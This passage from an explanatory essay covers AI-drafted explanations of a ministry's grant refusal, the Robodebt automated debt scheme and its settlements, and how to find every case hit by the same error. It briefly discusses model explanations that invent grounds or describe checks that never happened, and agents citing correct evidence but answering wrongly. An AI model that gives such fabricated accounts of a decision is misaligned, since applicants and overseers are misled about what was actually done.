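Suppose the association appeals, and the ministry asks a language model to explain the refusal. In the US, courts judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). In 2020 the Court confirmed that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons, but must make a new decision to rely on new ones.

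An explanation written after a decision is not always a problem. Australian officials often write a formal statement of reasons only after an applicant requests one, but it must give the reasons for the decision they actually made. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

Whether the model's explanation passes these tests depends on its content. An explanation that the ministry recorded an income of €262,000 and applied the €250,000 limit would accurately describe the original reason. The figure is false, but the association would know what to disprove. Adding that the ramp duplicated another project would supply a ground that nobody considered at the time. A claim that an official compared the letter with the accounts would be worse, because it would describe a safeguard that was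 never applied.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls agents' explanations of themselves a "post-hoc mirage" and would accept only records captured at the time. Gong and colleagues' experiments support this distrust, because their agents sometimes cited the right evidence and still gave the wrong answer. But an applicant mainly needs to know the facts, evidence and rule behind the refusal, not the model's internal calculations. An AI can draft that explanation if every statement links to an entry made before the decision, and an official checks the links and signs the explanation. If the record contains only the word "refuse", neither an AI nor an official can honestly supply the missing reason, so the ministry should decide the case again.

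### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm automated decisions can do when people have to challenge them one at a time. The scheme, which used no language models, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the system spread a person's income evenly over fortnights and treated the average as their actual earnings for each one.

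Take someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives:

13 × A$1,000 / 26 = A$500 per fortnight

The person correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the system assumed they had earned A$500 a fortnight and could produce a debt. The annual total and the arithmetic were correct, but the system wrongly assumed that people on benefits earn a steady income. The government relied on that assumption unless the recipient supplied other information.

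The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or nearly A$2,000 each on average. During the class action, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging.

Many people challenged their debts successfully, but winning an appeal could cancel one person's debt without stopping the scheme from sending debt letters to others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued.

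The 2021 judgment found little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, though they should have known that averaging was unreliable. A public inquiry with access to more documents reached a harsher view. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Albanese's government statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Commissioner Catherine Holmes on the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden.

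The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language notice of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and a way to bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. It further recommended letting the public service commissioner investigate former agency heads, so that they could be held accountable after leaving their jobs.

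The inquiry also affected compensation. The first settlement added A$112 million to the refunds, and the judge considered the negligence claims weak. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that claimants later sought to reopen that settlement because their lawyers had lacked important evidence that the inquiry obtained. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. The government did not admit liability.

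The notice proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for most people who had repaid money. Those who could prove greater harm could seek an individual assessment, with a limit of A$50,000 for personal injury. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects the individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is about the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements, so much of it appears to be money the government was never owed.

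### Searching for every affected case

When the library association proves that the ministry used the wrong column, the ministry should look for every application affected by the same error. Suppose agents wrote 10,000 letters, including 140 to applicants who used the same accounting template, and 60 of those 140 were wrongly refused. If one in 20 of the wrongly refused associations appealed, and the ministry corrected only those cases, it would fix three refusals and leave 57 in place. Checking all 140 files would take about 23 hours at ten minutes each.

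The search should start from the cause of the error, such as the template, the agent's version and the dates when it was in use. Searching only for incomes just above the limit would miss applicants whose false figure was much higher. The ministry should also check that its search was wide enough. If officials checked 300 random files from the other 9,860 and found no similar error, they could be 95% confident only that no more than about 98 of those 9,860 files contained one. A better method is to have a corrected agent read all the scans again, use software to compare its figures with the original figures, and have officials examine the differences. This would still miss any mistake that appears in both readings.

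People should not have to apply for a correction when the ministry can identify them. By the time of the first Robodebt settlement, the government had refunded 94% of the money it had recovered, or A$707.9 million of roughly A$751 million. The second settlement required people to register, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people were due compensation. The two figures are not comparable, because individual harm is harder to establish than a known repayment and not everyone was eligible. But a ministry that already has applicants' addresses and corrected income figures has little reason to make them apply.

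It should reopen wrong refusals even if the deadline for appeal has passed, correct every copy of the false figure, and tell any other body that received it. The search may also uncover organisations that received grants by mistake. Before asking for money back, an official should check each organisation's own accounts and give it a chance to respond, because an automated demand could repeat the original error.
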